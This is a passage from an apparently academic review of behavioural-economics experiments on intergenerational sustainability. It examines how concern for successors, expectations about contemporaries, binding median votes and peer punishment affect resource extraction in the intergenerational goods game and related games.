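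A visible threshold cannot explain all effects of successors, because neither Fischer and colleagues nor Spiller and Bolle used one. *Selfish now, or altruistic (for) tomorrow?*, by Ajdukovic, Spiegelman and Sutan, reports an experiment that kept the threshold constant and varied only who the successors were. At a French business school, 300 students first answered quiz questions in teams of five and then played a version of the IGG with five generations. In half the sessions, each team formed one generation. In the other half, the researchers spread each team over all five generations, so that taking too much could hurt one's own teammates. Players took significantly less when their teammates were spread across generations, and in four of those six sessions the pool lasted at least until the second generation.

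The rules and the 50-unit limit were the same in both cases, so players were responding to more than a number on the screen. But they may have cared only about their teammates. They may also have expected the others to hold back for the same reason, which would make their own restraint more likely to succeed.

### Norms, debts and pleasing the experimenter

Even if a perfect control showed that people hold back because successors exist, they might not care how the successors fare. Players who are told about a next group also learn that there is a right thing to do. Testori and Lo Iacono suspect that a change in social norms, or in personal beliefs about what one ought to do, explains their result, and they recommend asking players about both after every round. How much successors gain from the sacrifice matters a great deal to someone with a given β, but may matter little to someone who follows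 a norm. Varying that gain while holding constant what players give up would therefore help to separate the two motives.

A similar motive is warm glow, economists' term for the satisfaction people get from giving, regardless of how much good it does. According to Fischer and colleagues, warm glow explained people's choices well in an earlier experiment by Sadrieh with one player per generation, while a wish to give all generations equal opportunities did not explain them at all.

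Some players may also want to repay earlier generations by treating later ones as well as they were treated. If so, players who inherit more should leave more. Fischer and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the stock players received and how much they held back. This is only weak evidence against repayment, because the players did not know what their predecessors had started with and so could not tell whether a large stock came from their predecessors' generosity or from luck.

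Players may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Testori and Lo Iacono used neutral labels for the options and argue that removing the next generation carries less of this risk than emotional appeals or role-playing. Their reasoning is sound, but a player who reads that a new group will be unable to play or earn a bonus if the pool falls too low can easily guess which outcome counts as good, while players in the control get no such hint.

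### Speaking for future people

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the influence of successors by having someone stand in for them. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three students chose between a sustainable and an unsustainable option. It reports that groups made more sustainable choices when one member was asked to act as a deputy for future generations, but that the same method did not work in field experiments with the general public in Bangladesh.

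Making one of the three group members a deputy who argues for the sustainable option can change what the group does without changing how much anyone cares about future users. The other two may give way out of politeness or because they want to reach agreement, in which case the group's choice partly reflects the role that the experimenters assigned.

Shahen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying people who decided alone. In their game, each generation is one person, who chooses between X tokens and X − D tokens. Taking X lowers both options by D for every later person. If the first person can choose between 3,600 and 2,700 tokens and takes 3,600, the second can choose only between 2,700 and 1,800. Giving up D therefore saves D for each later person, as long as there is enough left to lose. With five people to come, a β above 0.2 justifies giving up D.

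Each student made this choice in 36 situations, without knowing which one was real and would determine the payment. Before each decision, some students imagined being the next person in line and said which option they would want the current person to choose. These students chose the sustainable option 45% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

The difference is less certain than it may look from the number of choices, because only 55 students were in the ordinary condition and 42 in the one with the exercise. A test that compares students rather than their individual choices gives a p-value of 0.072. Shahen and colleagues also excluded six students from the exercise condition and one from the ordinary condition because of missing answers. On the other hand, a separate test classed fewer of the students in the exercise condition as prosocial, meaning they tended to choose generous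 ways of dividing money with a stranger. After adjusting for this and other factors, the researchers estimate the effect at 16 percentage points.

The exercise mattered most when the sustainable option cost a large share of what the player had. In the ordinary condition, the estimated chance of choosing it fell from 41% to 27% as D rose relative to X. With the exercise, it stayed between 44% and 47%. Students were also about ten percentage points less likely to choose the sustainable option when all their predecessors had taken the unsustainable one than when none had. They may have been treating their successors as their predecessors had treated them, or they may have inferred from earlier choices what people normally do.

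Such an exercise may create concern for successors, or it may remind players of concern they already have but overlook while choosing between two sums of money. The share of sustainable choices rose by 19 points among the less generous students, from 20% to 39%, and by 11 points among the prosocial ones, from 45% to 56%. This fits the creation of new concern somewhat better, because one might expect a reminder to work best with people who are generous in other situations. However, prosocial students may have been thinking of successors already and so had less need of a reminder.

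However, there is little sign that imagining the next person's position changed the students' values in a lasting way. They took the test of generosity after the game, and only 33% of those who had done the exercise came out as prosocial, compared with 55% of the others. This gap may be due to chance differences between the groups.

The exercise may also work without any concern for successors. Even a completely selfish person in the next position would ask the present one to choose the sustainable option, because it leaves that person more tokens. After making this request, the student must either honour it or act against it. Shahen and colleagues suggest that the discomfort of this contradiction may explain the effect, although they also consider empathy a possible cause. A no-successor control would help here too, with students making the same request and then choosing in a version where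 their decision had no effect on the next person. If they still took the smaller sum more often than students who had made no request, they would be trying to be consistent rather than to help.

Choices people make after being asked to imagine themselves as successors show how they treat successors after that exercise, but provide little evidence about the β they arrived with. This distinction matters more for measuring concern than for a policymaker who only wants the resource to last.

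### Restraint and other measures of concern

Another test of what restraint means is whether players who hold back also show concern outside the game. In Shahen and colleagues' ordinary condition, prosocial students chose the sustainable option more than twice as often as the others. Each student decided alone, so loyalty to other group members cannot explain this gap. But even the prosocial students chose the unsustainable option more often than not, so generosity towards a stranger in the present is a poor predictor of any single choice about successors.

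In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch (2023) had students in Bern play in groups of four. Each student could take up to 20 points per trial, with each point worth one Swiss franc. In half of the 16 trials, taking more than 40 points in total cut the group's own payoffs by 80%. In the other half, it cut the payoffs of a group that would play about a week later. The screen showed the 40-point limit in both kinds of trial.

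Half of the 72 students typically stayed within their equal share of 10 points when the next group would suffer. The other half took about 7 points more in those trials than when their own group would suffer. The two halves behaved alike when their own money was at risk, and the researchers had excluded five people who failed a question about the limit. So the students who took too much from the next group evidently knew how to stay within the limit and did so when their own group would suffer.

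Two weeks later, the students rated how important various values were to them. Those who gave more weight to altruistic values had taken less at the next group's expense, and these values explained about 12% of the variation between students. Egoistic, hedonistic and environmental values did not predict behaviour. The delay makes it less likely that the students were justifying their earlier choices, though some may have remembered them. Altruistic people may also be more inclined to follow rules. The trials that affected the present group cannot rule this out, because self-interest was enough to keep nearly everyone within the limit in those trials.

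Immediately after the game, Baumgartner and colleagues also asked the students whose position they had imagined when the next group was at risk. Those who held back had thought more about the next group, while the others had thought more about the present one. The brain scans were harder to interpret. Students who held back showed less activity in a region linked to taking other people's perspectives, though the researchers had expected more. However, stronger communication between this region and others involved in perspective-taking and self-control was associated with more restraint.

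Testori and Lo Iacono found no significant relation between how many children participants had, which might seem a natural sign of concern for those who come later, and their choices in the game.

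## How expectations about contemporaries affect restraint

A player who takes the maximum may be indifferent to successors, or may care about them but expect the rest of the group to exhaust the pool anyway. Researchers therefore cannot use a single extraction choice to determine both how much a player cares about successors and what they expect others to do.

The same problem arises in games without successors. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Most people are "conditional cooperators", who give more when they expect others to give more. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) compared students who played such a game in March 2020 with others who played it that October, and the results were very different. One possible explanation was that the crisis had changed the students' beliefs about each other but not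 their preferences. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a stronger claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. It argues that cooperation is sustained by the players' beliefs about each other's altruism, and by how well those beliefs hold up against doubt, rather than by altruism itself.

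### One decider or three

If a generation has only one member, that person has no contemporaries to worry about. In an experiment at public science events in Montpellier in autumn 2024, Bayle and colleagues used one-person generations to separate concern for successors from expectations about contemporaries. Their study was still a working paper in April 2026.

The pool held 60 units, and the threshold was 30. A lone decider could take up to 60 units, while each member of a group of three could take up to 20 and could not talk to the others. A unit was worth €0.15 to a lone decider and €0.45 to a group member, so taking half the maximum instead of all of it cost either one €4.50.

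Participants made three extraction choices in advance: one for the first of five generations, one for the second to fourth (assuming the pool had survived), and one for the last, after which nobody would use the pool. The table shows how many took no more than half of their maximum.

| Position | Deciding alone | In groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 97.8% | 69.9% |
| Second to fourth | 96.4% | 76.4% |
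| Last generation | about 65% | about 63% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each), but the difference in the last row is not. If anything, group members had more reason than lone deciders to hold back. A lone decider who takes 30 units preserves an equal amount, worth €4.50, for one successor, while a group member whose restraint saves the pool preserves €4.50 for each of three people at the same personal cost.

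Bayle and colleagues conclude that cooperation with the future breaks down mainly because of conflict among contemporaries rather than indifference to successors. The choices for the last generation complicate this conclusion. Nobody inherits the pool from that generation, so these choices serve as a control. About 65% of lone deciders still took no more than half, compared with 97.8% when they had successors. Only this 33-point difference is evidence that successors mattered to them. In groups of three, the corresponding difference is about 7 points for the first generation and 13 for the next three.

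So successors affected behaviour much less when three people decided than when one did. But most lone deciders would apparently have held back even without successors, so their near-universal restraint doesn't mean that nearly all of them cared about successors.

Many participants who decided alone also left more than their successors could use. In the first generation, 62% took fewer than 30 units. The pool would have refilled completely if they had taken 30, so they gave up money without benefiting anyone. Some may have misunderstood the rule, and others may have disliked using up a resource. The money may also have mattered little, since Bayle and colleagues noticed that some participants were reluctant to accept payment.

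### Concern multiplied by belief

Bayle and colleagues propose a model to explain the gap between the two settings. In it, a group member's choice depends on concern, β, multiplied by belief, p, which is the player's estimate of the chance that the others do their part and the pool survives. A third quantity, z, is the most the player can take if the pool is to survive. If the player expects the other two to take 20 units between them, z is 10, and if the player expects them to take 25, z is 5.

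The condition for holding back follows in four steps.

1. A player who gives up on the pool takes 20 units, and a player who tries to save it takes z.
2. If the pool survives, the next generation can take 30 units without destroying it. The player values these at 30βp, the following generation's 30 units at 30(βp)², and so on. The total is 30βp/(1 − βp).
3. Trying to save the pool is worthwhile if z + 30βp/(1 − βp) ≥ 20.
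4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − βp and rearranging gives β·p ≥ (20 − z)/(50 − z).

In this model, players care less about more distant generations. A player with a β of 0.5 gives a unit half weight if the next generation receives it and a quarter weight if the generation after that does.

When z is 10, β·p must be at least 10/40, or 0.25. When z is 5, the player has to give up 15 units instead of 10, and the minimum rises to 15/45, or about 0.33. A player who expects the other two to take more than 30 takes 20, because restraint can't save the pool. A player who expects them to take 10 or less also takes 20, because the pool is safe in any case.

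A lone decider chooses between 30 and 60 units and depends on nobody else. Restraint then requires 30/(1 − β) ≥ 60, so β must be at least 0.5. This threshold is higher than the 0.25 for a group member who trusts the other two, because the lone decider must give up 30 units to preserve what the group member can preserve by giving up 10.

The following table applies these conditions to three imaginary players. Each believes that taking 10 units would give the pool its best chance, but they differ in how likely they think the others are to do their part.

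| Player | β | p | β·p | Units taken in a group | Units taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring pessimist | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20 | 30 |
| Nearly indifferent optimist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 60 |
| Moderately caring optimist | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 10 | 30 or 60: β is below 0.5, so 60 |

In the group, the first two players both take 20 units, although one of them, the pessimist, cares four times as much as the other. The third cares half as much as the pessimist but holds back. If each decided alone, their choices would show that the pessimist cares the most. However, Bayle and colleagues assigned different people to the group and solo settings, so they can compare only the overall rates, not the same person's choices in each.

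In the full version of the model, the more a player expects the others to take (z), the less likely the player thinks it is that a sacrifice will work (p). Moderate doubts about the other two players, who are strangers, can therefore outweigh a great deal of concern for future users (β). When z is 5, a forgiving player puts p at about 0.71 and holds back if β is at least 0.47. A player whose confidence falls in proportion to z puts p at 0.5 and needs a β of at least 0.67. A rigid player puts p at 0.25 and would need a β of 1.33, which is above the model's maximum of 1.

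The model is less convincing where it replaces everything the others might do with one expected total, because what matters to a player is the chance that their own choice decides whether the pool survives. Suppose the other two are equally likely to take 8, 16 or 40 units between them. They stay within their joint share of 20 in two cases out of three, but the player's choice between 10 and 20 matters only when they take 16, since the pool survives either way if they take 8 and is lost either way if they take 40.

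### How often the groups saved the pool

Bayle and colleagues report that a restraint rate of 69.9% gives a group a 0.397 chance of preserving the pool. But if three people each hold back at that rate, the chance that all three do so is 0.699³, or about 0.34. The reported 0.397 is the cube of 0.735, which the researchers use for the first generation without explaining why it differs from 0.699. For later generations they use 0.795 instead of 0.764.

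Neither substitute rate is possible with the 123 people who played in threes. The lower rate, 73.5%, falls between 90 people (73.2%) and 91 people (74.0%). Both rates would fit a sample of 117, with 86 people (73.5%) and 93 people (79.5%) holding back, so the calculation may have left out six participants. With the rates in the main comparison, the expected number of generations that find a full pool falls from 1.75 to 1.59.

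Cubing the rate also underestimates survival, because the pool's survival depends on the group's total extraction and not on whether each member keeps to 10 units. For example, extractions of 5, 10 and 15 preserve it. Bayle and colleagues therefore also drew 10,000 random sequences of generations from the participants' actual choices. The first group of three preserved the pool in 51.8% of these sequences, and an average of 2.23 of the five generations had access to it, compared with 4.68 for lone deciders. In roughly a third of the first groups that preserved the pool, someone had taken more than an equal share and the others had made up for it by taking less.

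Even if people behaved the same way in groups of three as they did alone, the resource would survive somewhat less often, because more people might take too much. But if group members had held back as often as lone deciders, all three would have held back in about 94% of groups. Most of the drop to 52% therefore comes from people making different choices when they share the decision.

### Who played in each setting

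Bayle and colleagues report 371 participants in the methods section of their preprint, but their main comparison includes only 260, of whom 137 decided alone and 123 decided in groups of three. They do not explain the difference, but they write that they kept all completed responses, so the other 111 people may have left before finishing. If people who found the three-player game confusing or unpleasant were more likely to leave, the two samples would no longer be comparable.

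The assignment to the two settings was only partly random. On the last of the four days, the researchers already had enough lone deciders and ran only the three-player version, so all the lone deciders came from the first three days. The last day supplied 62 of the 123 group members. The first three days had a strong environmental focus. The announcement of the first session, MedNight's *Behavioural economics and the oceans* (2024), offered the experiment alongside short talks on water, oceans and resources, and the science festival that hosted the next two sessions had an ocean theme. Bayle and colleagues mention no such theme for the last day.

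Visitors to these events may well care more about the environment than the general public does, which would make 97.8% a poor estimate of how most people would behave. But this may not explain the gap between the settings. Restraint in the last generation was almost the same in both, which would be surprising if the group members were less inclined to conserve. Participants' scores on two questionnaires about environmental attitudes also did not predict their choices.

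Confusion explains some of the gap between lone deciders and group members. More than half of the 260 participants made at least one mistake on the control questions, and the three-player rule is easier to misread. Nobody in a group can take more than 20 units, so a player who forgets that the limit of 30 applies to the total may think that every choice is safe. Among participants who made no mistakes, 98.5% of lone deciders held back in both the first and later generations, compared with 75.0% of group members in the first generation and 85.7% in later ones. Excluding participants who made mistakes narrows the gap in later generations from 20 percentage points to 13.

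### Pessimism, matching and compensation

Bayle and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected the others to do, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their claim that pessimism caused the depletion rests on how well the model fits participants' choices. They also cite a large study of civic honesty as evidence that people overestimate how selfish others are, but that study was not about shared resources.

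Restraint rose from 69.9% in the first generation to 76.4% in later ones, which gives some support to the claim that expectations about contemporaries affect restraint. Players in later generations know that an earlier group saved the pool, and can infer that their own contemporaries might do the same. Lone deciders had no contemporaries to form expectations about, and their restraint did not rise. But at 97.8% it had little room to rise, so the comparison does not rule out another explanation, which is that group members may have wanted to treat their successors as their predecessors had treated them.

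When researchers did ask players about their expectations, the answers fit the pessimism account less well. In Fischer and colleagues' slow-growth condition, players overestimated how much the others would hold back, and most held back less than they expected the others to. But that game, unlike this one, gives selfish players a financial reason to hold back more when others hold back less.

Expectations can also affect players who are not thinking about whether their restraint will work. A conditional cooperator may take as much as the others simply to avoid being the only one to sacrifice. The table compares such a player with one who wants only to save the pool while giving up as little as possible, and who cares enough about successors to make that sacrifice.

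| Expected total of the other two | A player trying to save the pool takes | A player matching the others takes | A selfish player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 36 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

When the two players expect the others to take 24 units, the first takes less to compensate for the excess, while the second takes more too. When they expect the others to take exactly their share, both take 10 units, so a player who takes 10 could be either type.

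Choices in the three-player groups clustered at 5, 15 and 20 units as well as at 10. Bayle and colleagues interpret the cluster at 5 as strategic sacrifice, in which a player expects the other two to take 25 together and takes less to compensate. However, only 29% of group members took less than their equal share in the first generation, compared with 62% of lone deciders, who had nobody to compensate for. At least some of the low extractions in groups therefore probably had the same non-strategic causes.

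Despair is harder to accept as an explanation for the players who took 15 units, because someone who believes the pool is lost gains nothing by leaving 5 units behind. These players may have expected their contemporaries to take 15 each and matched them, or they may have counted on the others to take very little. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some participants told themselves the pool would survive anyway, which gave them an excuse to take more. If so, wanting more units would have led to the belief, and asking people about their expectations would not be enough to establish what caused their choices.

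A better test would ask each player to choose an extraction for every possible total taken by the other two, with the actual total determining which choice counts. Players would then know what their restraint could achieve in their own generation, although they would still have to guess what later generations would do. Players trying to save the pool would take less as the others' total rose from 10 to 30, then take 20 once it passed 30. Players matching the others would take steadily more as the total rose. Separately asking players what total they expect would show how many had been acting on pessimism about the others.

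Letting players punish their contemporaries can also change what they expect of each other. In one condition of *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, players could punish members of their own generation but not of earlier or later ones. This roughly doubled what the researchers call the sustainability rate, although the last group still rarely benefited. Successors were equally deserving in both conditions, so part of the failure without punishment must have come from relations within the group. But punishment also gives a completely selfish player a reason to contribute, so the improvement doesn't show how much players had cared about successors but expected too little of each other.

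### Sole responsibility

People may also feel less obliged to hold back in a group than when deciding alone, even if they are confident that the others will hold back. A lone decider is solely responsible if the pool collapses, but in a group of three, each member can put some of the blame on the other two, and nobody can be sure that their own choice made the difference.

The model of Bayle and colleagues assumes that a player's concern for future users, β, is the same alone and in a group. If sharing a decision makes people feel less responsible, β would be lower in a group, and the high rate of restraint among people deciding alone would not show how much group members cared. Earlier research cited by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because interventions that stressed responsibility made people more generous towards future generations.

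The existing results cannot distinguish diffused responsibility from pessimism about what others will take. Both predict that people hold back less in groups than alone when successors exist, but not in the last generation, when there is no outcome to be responsible for and no reason to worry about what others take. Higher restraint after an earlier success is also consistent with both, since people may feel more responsible when their group could be the one to end a successful run.

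One way to separate them would be to have three people each choose between 0 and 60 units as if deciding alone, then draw one of the three at random. Only that person's choice would count, and only that person would keep the units. The others' choices could not make anyone's restraint futile, so people who care about future users but expect others to take too much should hold back as often as lone deciders. But each of the three would know that someone else would probably determine the outcome. If restraint still fell well below the rate among lone deciders, pessimism about the others could not be the reason.

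## What binding votes reveal about concern for later users

A binding vote gives players who care about their successors less reason to worry about how much the others will take. When Hauser and colleagues added median voting to the IGG, each of the five players proposed an amount to extract, and every player then received the middle amount.

Without a vote, 68% of the 130 players who had a decision to make took 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only 4 survived the first. Two were still full for the third generation, and none for the fourth. The other 350 recruits in that condition inherited an empty pool and had nothing to decide. With a vote, 88% of players proposed 10 units or fewer, and all 20 pools lasted until the random draw ended the game.

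The experiment had seven conditions with 20 pools each. In the partial voting condition, the median vote bound only three of the five players. The other two took as much as they chose, without learning the result of the vote.

| Condition | T | δ | Generations that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 50% | 0.8 | 6% |
| Median vote | 50% | 0.8 | 100% |
| Median vote, lower δ | 50% | 0.7 | 94% |
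| Median vote, lowest δ | 50% | 0.6 | 89% |
| Median vote, lower T | 40% | 0.8 | 81% |
| Median vote, lowest T | 30% | 0.8 | 71% |
| Partial vote | 50% | 0.8 | 32% |

These percentages count every generation that inherited an empty pool as a failure, so an early collapse weighs more heavily in a long game. In the first generation, at least 19 of the 20 pools survived in every condition with a full vote. (One of the researchers' tables gives the results for the two lower thresholds the other way round, but only the order shown here fits the number of groups in each condition.)

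Hauser and colleagues estimate that cutting δ by 0.1 reduced the share of full pools by 4.6 percentage points, while cutting T by ten points reduced it by 14.6. This is odd if voters were weighing their own loss against their successors' gain, because the low-δ and low-T versions require about the same concern for successors. At a δ of 0.6, a pivotal voter gives up 10 units to leave successors an expected 75 if they sustain the pool, or 60 if the next generation empties it, which requires a β of at least 0.13 to 0.17. At a T of 30%, the voter gives up 14 units to leave an expected 120 or 80, which requires a β of at least 0.12 to 0.18. Voters preserved the pool less often when they had to give up more themselves.

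Another possible reason is that 10 units looks like a moderate request whatever the threshold (T) is. A median of 10 saves the pool when T is 50% but destroys it when T is 30%.

### One proposal for everyone

Most of the difference between 4 surviving pools and 20 comes from the way the voting rule combines players' choices, rather than from a change in how they treated their successors. Suppose that each of the five players independently picks either 10 or 20 units. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five pick 10, whereas with a median vote it survives if at least three do.

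| Chance that a player picks 10 | Survival without a vote | Survival with a median vote |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.68⁵ = 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 0.88⁵ = 53% | 99% |

If the rule changes but players behave as they did without a vote, survival rises from 15% to 81%. Adding the extra restraint that Hauser and colleagues saw under voting then brings it to 99%. If the restraint is added first, survival rises from 15% to 53%, and changing the rule brings it to 99%. The rule accounts for 66 of the 84 percentage points in the first calculation and 46 in the second, which is more than half in both.

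Little of that gain depends on the majority. If the experimenters applied one randomly chosen player's choice to all five players, 68% of pools would survive a generation, compared with 15% when no choice is binding. Using the middle proposal instead adds only 13 percentage points.

Over many generations, though, the players' own choices matter a lot. If 81% of pools survive each generation, about 4% last fifteen generations. If 99% survive each generation (98.6% before rounding), about 81% last that long. For a resource to last, it therefore needs both the binding rule and the additional restraint.

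Hauser and colleagues ran a similar check with their participants' actual choices, drawing new groups at random in thousands of simulated games. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools were still full under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting. The 1.5% corresponds to a survival rate of roughly 75% per generation, compounded over 15 generations. In the real experiment, 14 of the 20 pools survived the first generation under partial voting.

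The researchers expected partial voting to fail for two reasons: the two unbound players could take too much, and the others might give up because they feared this. The first reason may be enough to explain the low survival rate. If each of the five players independently has an 88% chance of picking 10, both unbound players and at least two of the three voters will do so 74% of the time, which is close to the 70% of pools that survived the first generation. The low survival rate is therefore poor evidence that partial voting made players care less about later users or give up.

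### What a vote costs

When there is no vote, a player who takes 10 units instead of 20 gives up 10 units for certain. A vote for 10 costs much less on average, because it changes the result only if exactly two of the other four players vote for 10. If each of them does so with a probability of 0.88, the chance of this is 6 × 0.88² × 0.12², or about 7%. The expected cost is about 0.7 units, or just over 3 cents.

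The chance of helping successors is also smaller, but a surviving pool is worth more to them when groups vote, because later groups will probably preserve it too. The table below continues the simplified game, with 68% of players picking 10 without a vote and 88% with one. It assumes that later generations behave like the present one.

| | Without a vote | With a median vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one player's restraint saves the pool | 21% | 7% |
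| Expected value of a saved pool to all successors | 60 units | 192 units |
| Expected gain to successors from one player's restraint | 12.8 units | 12.8 units |
| Expected cost to the player | 10 units | 0.7 units |
| β needed to justify restraint | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Restraint happens to have the same expected benefit for successors with or without a vote, but the player gives up about fifteen times as much without one. A player with a β of 0.2 would therefore take 20 units without a vote but vote for 10 with one. The rise in restraint from 68% to 88% does not necessarily mean that anyone cared more about later users.

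The 68% who held back without a vote are harder to explain, because few people value a unit for a stranger at almost 0.8 of a unit for themselves. Many of these players probably overestimated how often others would hold back, or wanted to do their share whether or not it helped.

Votes may be weak evidence of concern because they let people express their values at little expected cost. Political scientists and economists call this expressive voting, in which people vote to affirm their beliefs with little thought of changing the result. A player may vote for restraint to feel like someone who provides for the future when the expected cost is 3 cents, but might well take the maximum if holding back cost the full 50 cents.

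Selfish players have no reason to vote for restraint, however little it costs. A vote for 20 either makes no difference to the voter's earnings or raises them by 10 units. A vote for 10 therefore indicates some motive other than money, unless the voter has misunderstood the game, but it is little evidence of how strong that motive is.

The wording of the question may also have affected players' answers. Players without a vote had to say how many units they wanted to extract, while voters had to say how many units each player *should* extract. The second question invites people to think about a fair rule for everyone, and that alone may have changed some voters' answers.

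An experiment could test for expressive voting by making votes count less often. Players could be told that in nine games out of ten, a computer will ignore their votes and set the group's extraction by a coin toss. The expected cost of voting for 10 and the expected benefit to successors would both fall by nine-tenths, so players who weigh one against the other should vote as before. Players who vote to express their values should vote for 10 more often, because the expected cost is lower.

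### When the threshold is uncertain

Balmford and colleagues tested whether voting still works when players do not know exactly how much the pool can bear. The threshold was always 40 units, but half of the groups were told only that it lay between 30 and 50. Decisions were made by 415 online participants, with ten pools per condition.

| Condition | Players who chose 8 units or fewer | Groups that left a full pool |
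|---|---|---|
| No vote, known threshold | 52% | 2 of 12 (16.7%) |
| No vote, uncertain threshold | 48% | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Median vote, known threshold | 76% | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Median vote, uncertain threshold | 64% | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

Voting worked about as well with an uncertain threshold as with a known one, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. In earlier experiments with ordinary public goods, uncertainty about the threshold often reduced cooperation. Balmford and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made little difference to the groups without a vote because so few of their pools survived anyway.

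When the threshold is uncertain, players' choices also show how much they are willing to give up for safety. If everyone takes 6 units, the pool survives even in the worst case. If everyone takes 8, it survives only about half the time, assuming all thresholds between 30 and 50 are equally likely. Among players without a vote, uncertainty seems to have made some more careful and others more hopeful. Fewer chose exactly 8 when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, while more chose 6 or fewer and more chose 10, which is safe only if the threshold is at the very top of the range.

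Balmford and colleagues ran a simulation that applied the median rule to the choices of players without a vote, to separate the rule's direct effect from the effect of voting on people's choices.

| Simulated pools that survive each generation | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made without a vote, added up | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| The same choices, with the median rule applied | 32.8% | 55.8% |
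| Choices made under voting, with the median rule applied | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When the threshold is known, the rule accounts for only 14 of the 71 percentage points, and the change in people's choices accounts for the other 57. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the rule accounted for most of the difference.

But the 32.8% depends heavily on the choices of ten people. The simulation covers 20 generations, and for every generation after the first, the researchers drew players from participants who had also played after the first generation. Only ten people had done so without a vote and with a known threshold, because most of the pools had already collapsed. Four of the ten chose 8 units or fewer. If each player has a 40% chance of holding back, at least three out of five will do so 32% of the time, close to the simulated result.

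The 50 players in the first generation give a better estimate. Without a vote, 54% of them held back, and with that share the median rule alone would save about 57% of pools. Survival was 20% without a vote and 90% with one, so the rule accounts for about 37 points of the increase and the change in choices for about 33. The change in choices probably mattered more here than in the original experiment because only a slim majority held back, so the median rule alone could not reliably save the pool.

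Balmford and colleagues also asked players to predict what each of the other four would choose. Without a vote, the average choice determines whether the pool survives, and players' own choices followed the average they expected. With a vote, their choices followed the median they expected instead. Players evidently understood the rules to some extent, although they earned nothing for accurate predictions.

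Voters also chose less than players without a vote who had the same expectations. The researchers' estimates imply a difference of about 2 units for someone who expected all the others to choose 8. Greater optimism about contemporaries therefore cannot fully explain why voters hold back more. Balmford and colleagues conclude that voting itself encourages cooperation, but the low cost of a vote would also lead people to choose less.

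### Punishment instead of a vote

A vote restrains selfish players only if somebody enforces it. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman studied what happens when players have to discipline each other instead. They recruited 420 students at two German universities for their giving version of the IGG, in which each group of three must contribute at least €15. In about half the sessions, players saw what the others in their group had given and could then pay €1 to take €3 away from one of them, up to twice per person.

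The game reached the second group in 5 of 17 sessions without punishment (29%) and in 10 of 18 with it (56%). The fourth and last group benefited in none of the sessions without punishment and in 3 of the 18 with it. The share of individual players who gave at least €5 rose less, from 68% to 79%, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

When everyone has to contribute, a small change in behaviour can make a large difference to survival. If each of three players contributes €5 with a probability of 68%, all three contribute 31% of the time. Raising that probability to 79% means all three contribute 49% of the time. A binding median vote would raise the 31% to 76% without any change in behaviour, because two of the three players would be enough.

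Players punished almost exclusively in groups that had missed the €15 target. In the first generation, 42% of the members of these groups paid to punish someone. The game was already over, so neither they nor their successors could gain anything from it. Lohse and Waichman note that a pure altruist would not punish here, because it only makes someone else poorer.

More than 90% of the players gave a reason for punishing that showed concern for fairness towards later groups. They seem to have been angry that others had broken a norm that protects successors. β, the weight on what successors receive, does not capture this kind of concern.

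Nobody punished in the third generation, when missing the target did less harm because only one group was still to come. Only two groups missed the target at that stage, so this is only weak evidence that players adjusted their punishment to the damage.

Average earnings across all generations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of session, because the fees and fines from punishment offset what later groups gained.

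### Votes that did not protect successors

In *A caring majority secures the future*, a commentary on the original IGG experiment, Putterman (2014) overstates the result by presenting it as showing that people pass resources on only when majority rule curbs free-riders. Even in that experiment, two-thirds of the players without a vote gave up money, and a few of their pools survived the first generation. In Montpellier, nearly everyone who decided alone preserved the pool. Majority rule also protects successors only if most voters want to protect them.

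In a voting experiment in Japan, most participants did not choose the option that spared later groups. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, analysed the choices of 144 students in groups of three, spread over six generations. They used the same game that Shahen and colleagues gave to people deciding alone. The first group voted on whether to take 3,600 or 2,700 yen, and its members shared the money equally. Whenever a group took the larger sum, every later group lost 900 yen.

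Only about a fifth of the individual votes went to the smaller, sustainable sum. Simulated groups formed from these votes chose it 9% of the time. Majority rule makes a minority view even rarer in group decisions. If 20% of people favour an option, they form a majority in only about 10% of groups of three. In the IGG, this effect helped successors because those who wanted to take more were the minority.

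Katsuki and Hizen offer two reasons for the difference. First, their students could choose only the sustainable sum or 3,600 yen, so anyone who wanted slightly more than the sustainable sum had to take the full 3,600. Second, choosing the larger sum only reduced what later groups could earn, whereas taking too much in the IGG ends the game for everyone who follows.

The sacrifice also achieves less in the Japanese game. A group gives up 900 yen to save the next group 900 yen. This sacrifice does more good than harm only if further groups follow, and the students did not know how many there would be. In the main version of the IGG, a group that takes 50 units instead of 100 leaves its successors an expected 80 units, even if the next generation empties the pool.

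The researchers then gave some voters a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups. Only about half of these proxy votes went to the sustainable option. Simulated groups chose it 15% of the time when one member had a second vote, and 17% of the time when all three did. Voters cast most of their own votes for the larger sum either way. Some people may be willing to represent later groups when asked, but still prefer not to give up their own money for them.

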